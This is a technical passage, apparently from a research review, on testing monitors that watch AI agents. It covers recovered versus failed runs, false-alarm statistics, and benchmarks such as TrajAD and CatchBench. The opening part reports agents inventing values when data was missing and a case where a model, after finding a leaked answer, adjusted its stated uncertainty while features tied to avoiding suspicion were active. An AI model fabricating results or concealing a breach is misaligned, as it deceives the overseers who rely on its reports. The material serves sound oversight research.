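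Repeat runs are the most practical test for someone without access to the model's internals. Kaynar and colleagues ran a version of this test by comparing agents with and without an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values. When the system denied permission, the instruction cut invented answers from about 15% to 6%. With partial data, it made little difference (38% without it, 40% with it), which suggests that the agents didn't report the problem because they hadn't noticed it. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised invented answers from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, which also fits that explanation.

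Developers can also examine a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity associated with particular concepts. Anthropic did this in the case of the leaked answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with avoiding suspicion became active later, as the model adjusted its stated uncertainty. This evidence distinguishes an accidental breach from a deliberate cover-up within the same run.

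An active feature shows that a concept is present, but doesn't show that the concept caused the action. In a separate experiment, strongly amplifying a feature associated with unsafe code made the model more likely to refuse. Internal evidence is most convincing when it is consistent with what the agent wrote and did, as it is here.

A monitor can reject a false result before anyone determines whether the agent meant to deceive, but the developer's response depends on the answer. If the agent lacked information, the developer can supply it or make the tool report missing data. If the evidence points to concealment, the developer should also recheck the agent's earlier successful runs, using only logs that the agent couldn't change.

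## Testing a monitor on runs that go backward

A test can show how a monitor handles recoveries and hidden reversals only if the test set contains them, and many test sets contain very few. Only one of the 196 parcel episodes on which Wang and colleagues tested REMORA included an error. Zhang and colleagues planted faults in sound runs for AgentForesight and discarded every run in which the agents recovered, so both the safe and the unsafe runs contain few recoveries.

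### Five groups of runs

| Group | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Straight successes | The agent edits, tests and submits without an error | False alarms |
| Recovered successes | Run A | False alarms, and how long an alarm stays on after the repair |
| Failures without backward moves | The agent adds up half the rows and reports the total | Share caught, and how early |
| Failures with many backward moves | The agent tries the same failing edit until its budget runs out | Share caught, and how early |
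| Clean final state, harmful path | The agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge | Share of lasting effects and rule breaches that the monitor lists |

A run that broke a safety rule or left a lasting side effect belongs in the last group even if it completed the task. Otherwise the test would count a correct flag as a false alarm.

For runs that recover and succeed, a test should report both the share with any false alarm and the share with a false alarm still on at the end. If the monitor stops the agent at the first alarm, only the share with any alarm matters.

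### Why results must be reported by group

Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 1% of straight successes and 20% of recovered ones. If a share s of the sound test runs are recoveries, the overall rate is

(1 − s) × 1% + s × 20%

The monitor's overall false-alarm rate is 2.9% when a tenth of the sound runs are recoveries and 10.5% when half are. The monitor is the same in both cases, so a developer could make it look better by adding easy runs without recoveries to the test.

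The share of successful runs that include a recovery varies this much in practice. In *HexaShell* (2026), a system for agents that control robots by writing code, the robot dropped something in 289 of 1,019 episodes. Of those 289, 28% still succeeded, compared with 80% of the rest, so recoveries from a drop made up about 12% of the successes. In the command-line runs of *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful runs had recovered from an error. With those two shares, the monitor above would have overall false-alarm rates of 3.3% and 14.5%.

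Pooling hides missed failures too. A loop detector may catch nearly every failure with many backward moves but almost none of the others. Its overall score then depends mainly on how many of each kind the test contains.

### Four ways to obtain the runs

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Natural traces | How often each group occurs, and what real errors look like | What would have happened if the agent had acted differently |
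| Injected faults | How the agent and monitor respond to a known fault at a known time | How often the fault occurs in ordinary use |
| Edited traces | Whether the monitor finds a change at a known step | How a real agent and environment would have reacted |
| Re-running from a checkpoint | How often this agent recovers from a given state | How another agent would do, or what happens to effects outside the checkpoint |

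Natural traces are the most realistic but contain few recoveries. At HexaShell's rate, a developer would need about 3,800 episodes to collect 300 successes after a drop. Someone would also have to find the errors and repairs in those episodes.

Injecting a fault into a live run produces recoveries faster than waiting for them to occur naturally. *RoboStep* (2026) disturbed simulated robots in the middle of a task, for example by making them drop a cube or moving the target. The robot's controller receives the number of the current step in the task. When that number could only go up, the robot recovered in 3 of 200 episodes. When a vision-language model could set it back to an earlier step, the same controller recovered in 152, without any further training. The comparison isolates the effect of letting the step number go back, which natural traces can't do. But the study used only two simple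 kinds of disturbance, so the results may not apply to errors that the robot makes itself.

For coding agents, re-running from a checkpoint is often practical. *DUPLEX* (2026) saves the program's files in the version-control system Git after every step and records which version belongs to which step, so it can restore the files and the agent's context together. A developer could restart an agent many times from step 7 of runs A and B and get both repairs and failures. These runs make a demanding test because they are identical up to the restart, so the monitor can't use the difficulty of the task to tell them apart.

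### How TrajAD builds its anomalous runs

Edited traces are cheap to produce in large numbers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built a dataset of 63,484 runs this way, half normal and half anomalous. They took a successful run, changed one step, preferably in the middle, and had a language model write the rest of the run to fit the change. The anomalies are of three kinds:

- *Task failure:* the changed step contains faulty reasoning or a wrong action.
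- *Inefficiency:* the run includes a loop or detour that doesn't affect the result.
- *Unwarranted continuation:* the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already done.

Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on these runs. On new runs of the same tasks, it reached an F1 score of 81.8%, up from 70.4% before training. It also named the faulty step and described the fault acceptably in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model did so in more than 9.1%.

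#### Is legitimate recovery among the normal examples?

Liu and colleagues call a run inefficient if a shorter run could have achieved the same outcome. Without the wrong edit to file C, the agent in run A could have finished in six steps instead of eleven, so run A is inefficient and counts as an anomaly. The same is true of nearly every recovery, since the agent could have skipped both the error and the repair.

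The normal runs come from *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They average 3.9 turns, which leaves little room for an agent to make a mistake, notice it and repair it. About half are reference solutions rewritten as agent runs, or action sequences that a search program found to be optimal. GPT-4 produced much of the rest by attempting the tasks, so some runs may include a failed query followed by a corrected one. Liu and colleagues then kept only runs whose reasoning another model judged sound. A few recoveries may remain, but the dataset doesn't label them.

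The F1 score therefore doesn't show how the trained model treats recoveries. The training labels encourage flagging them, because every detour that ends in success is labeled an anomaly. To adapt the method, a developer could add real recoveries to the normal half and reserve the inefficiency label for repetition that neither produced new information nor repaired anything.

Edits can also leave clues. In preliminary tests, models found the right step up to about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it, so Liu and colleagues also require a matching description of the error.

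### CatchBench: scoring growing prefixes

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) edited traces by changing which earlier step a later one depended on, but a simple rule could find every edit from the inconsistency it left behind. A second version, which changed a value in a tool call instead, removed that clue but still failed at least one of their checks, so they didn't treat either set as evidence. Before trusting edited traces, a developer should test whether a rule that uses only position, length or format can find the edits.

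CatchBench tests early warning on natural runs instead: 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym and 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench. The researchers cut each run after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its steps and measured how well different methods separated failures from successes. They set an AUROC of 0.70 as the bar for a useful warning. They excluded runs of fewer than four steps so that early and late cuts would differ.

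The table compares a predictor that uses all structural features, including the dependencies between steps, with two that use only the prefix's size and event counts.

| Runs | Predictor | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Size, straight-line fit | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.655 |
| SWE-Gym | Size, flexible curve | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| SWE-Gym | All features | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
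| τ-bench | Size, straight-line fit | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.616 |
| τ-bench | Size, flexible curve | 0.621 | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.629 |
| τ-bench | All features | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.643 | 0.665 |

On SWE-Gym, the full predictor passes the threshold using only a quarter of the run, but a flexible curve fitted to size does about as well. On τ-bench, no method reaches 0.70, even using the whole run.

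Cutting runs by percentage also makes size a better predictor than it would be in live use. If the first quarter of a run has five steps, the whole run must have about 20, and failed SWE-Gym runs tend to be shorter than successful ones. In live use, the run's final length isn't known at step 5. A more realistic test would score every run still in progress at fixed points, such as steps 5, 10 and 20.

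Excluding very short runs needs similar care. It made little difference to τ-bench, where every run with at least two steps also had at least four, but it could remove much of a collection like AgentBank. Most of the removed runs would probably be straight, which would change the mix of groups. CatchBench also labels these runs only by outcome, so its scores combine straight and recovered successes.

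### How many runs each group needs

If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without one, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n.

| Sound runs without a false alarm | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

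A monitor with no false alarms in 25 recovered runs could still interrupt one recovery in nine. Showing that its false-alarm rate on recoveries is below 1% takes about 300 recovered runs with no false alarms, or 473 with one. Runs that succeed without needing to recover can't count toward these totals, because they provide little evidence of how the monitor treats recoveries.

Real tests are often much smaller. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a failure monitor raised a false alarm on one of a physical robot's eight successful attempts. That is a rate of 13%, but the true rate could be as high as 47%. The monitor's AUROC was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

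Testing 100 runs in each failure group gives a rough estimate of the share the monitor misses. If it misses 20 of the 100 runs in a group, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%.

These figures assume independent runs. The 660 τ-bench runs in CatchBench are four models' attempts at 165 tasks, so Zhao and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks. A developer who restarted one damaged checkpoint 300 times would learn a lot about that checkpoint but little about recoveries in general.

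### Why interventions need repeated paired runs

A developer can test alarms on recorded runs, but testing an intervention means running the agent again, and the results can vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 coding runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks in every configuration. The success rate of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes through the tasks. Setting the model's sampling randomness to zero didn't remove the variation.

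Small differences early in a run can change the result. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently. In one run it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

If σ is the standard deviation between passes and δ the improvement to detect, each version of the agent needs about

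n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

passes for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With the typical σ of 1.5 points, this means 9 passes for an improvement of two points and 36 for one point. A five-point improvement needs only two.

Pairing runs by task removes differences in difficulty, but not this randomness. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the usual test for paired successes and failures treats each outcome as fixed, although another attempt might have ended differently. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system that diagnoses rare diseases, shows that single runs can mislead. Its developers removed components that could not affect the ranking of diagnoses, but after one removal, results changed for 57 of 624 patients because the model had produced a new ranking. A test of a monitor should include a similar control, in which the monitor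 runs but never intervenes.

A monitor based on a language model adds its own variation to the results. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a language-model judge scored the same recorded runs three times, and the measured success rate varied by up to 1.9 points. Scoring the same recorded runs repeatedly separates the monitor's variation from the agent's.

In the most direct test, the developer saves the agent's state when the monitor raises an alarm, then continues the run from that state several times with the intervention and several times without it. The numbers below are invented.

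| Saved state | Successes without advice | Successes with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs A and B, step 7 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Agent repeating a failed edit | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Overall, the advice raises success from 40% to 50%, but it may be harming agents that would have recovered without it, as LivePlan's advice sometimes did. A difference of three successes could be luck, so the developer needs many saved states of each kind.

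The developer should sort these states by how often the agent recovers from them without help in a separate batch of runs. The five groups can't be used for sorting because they depend on how a run ends, which the intervention can change. If the same runs were used for both sorting and comparison, states where the agent got lucky without help would look recoverable, and the advice would seem more harmful there than it is.
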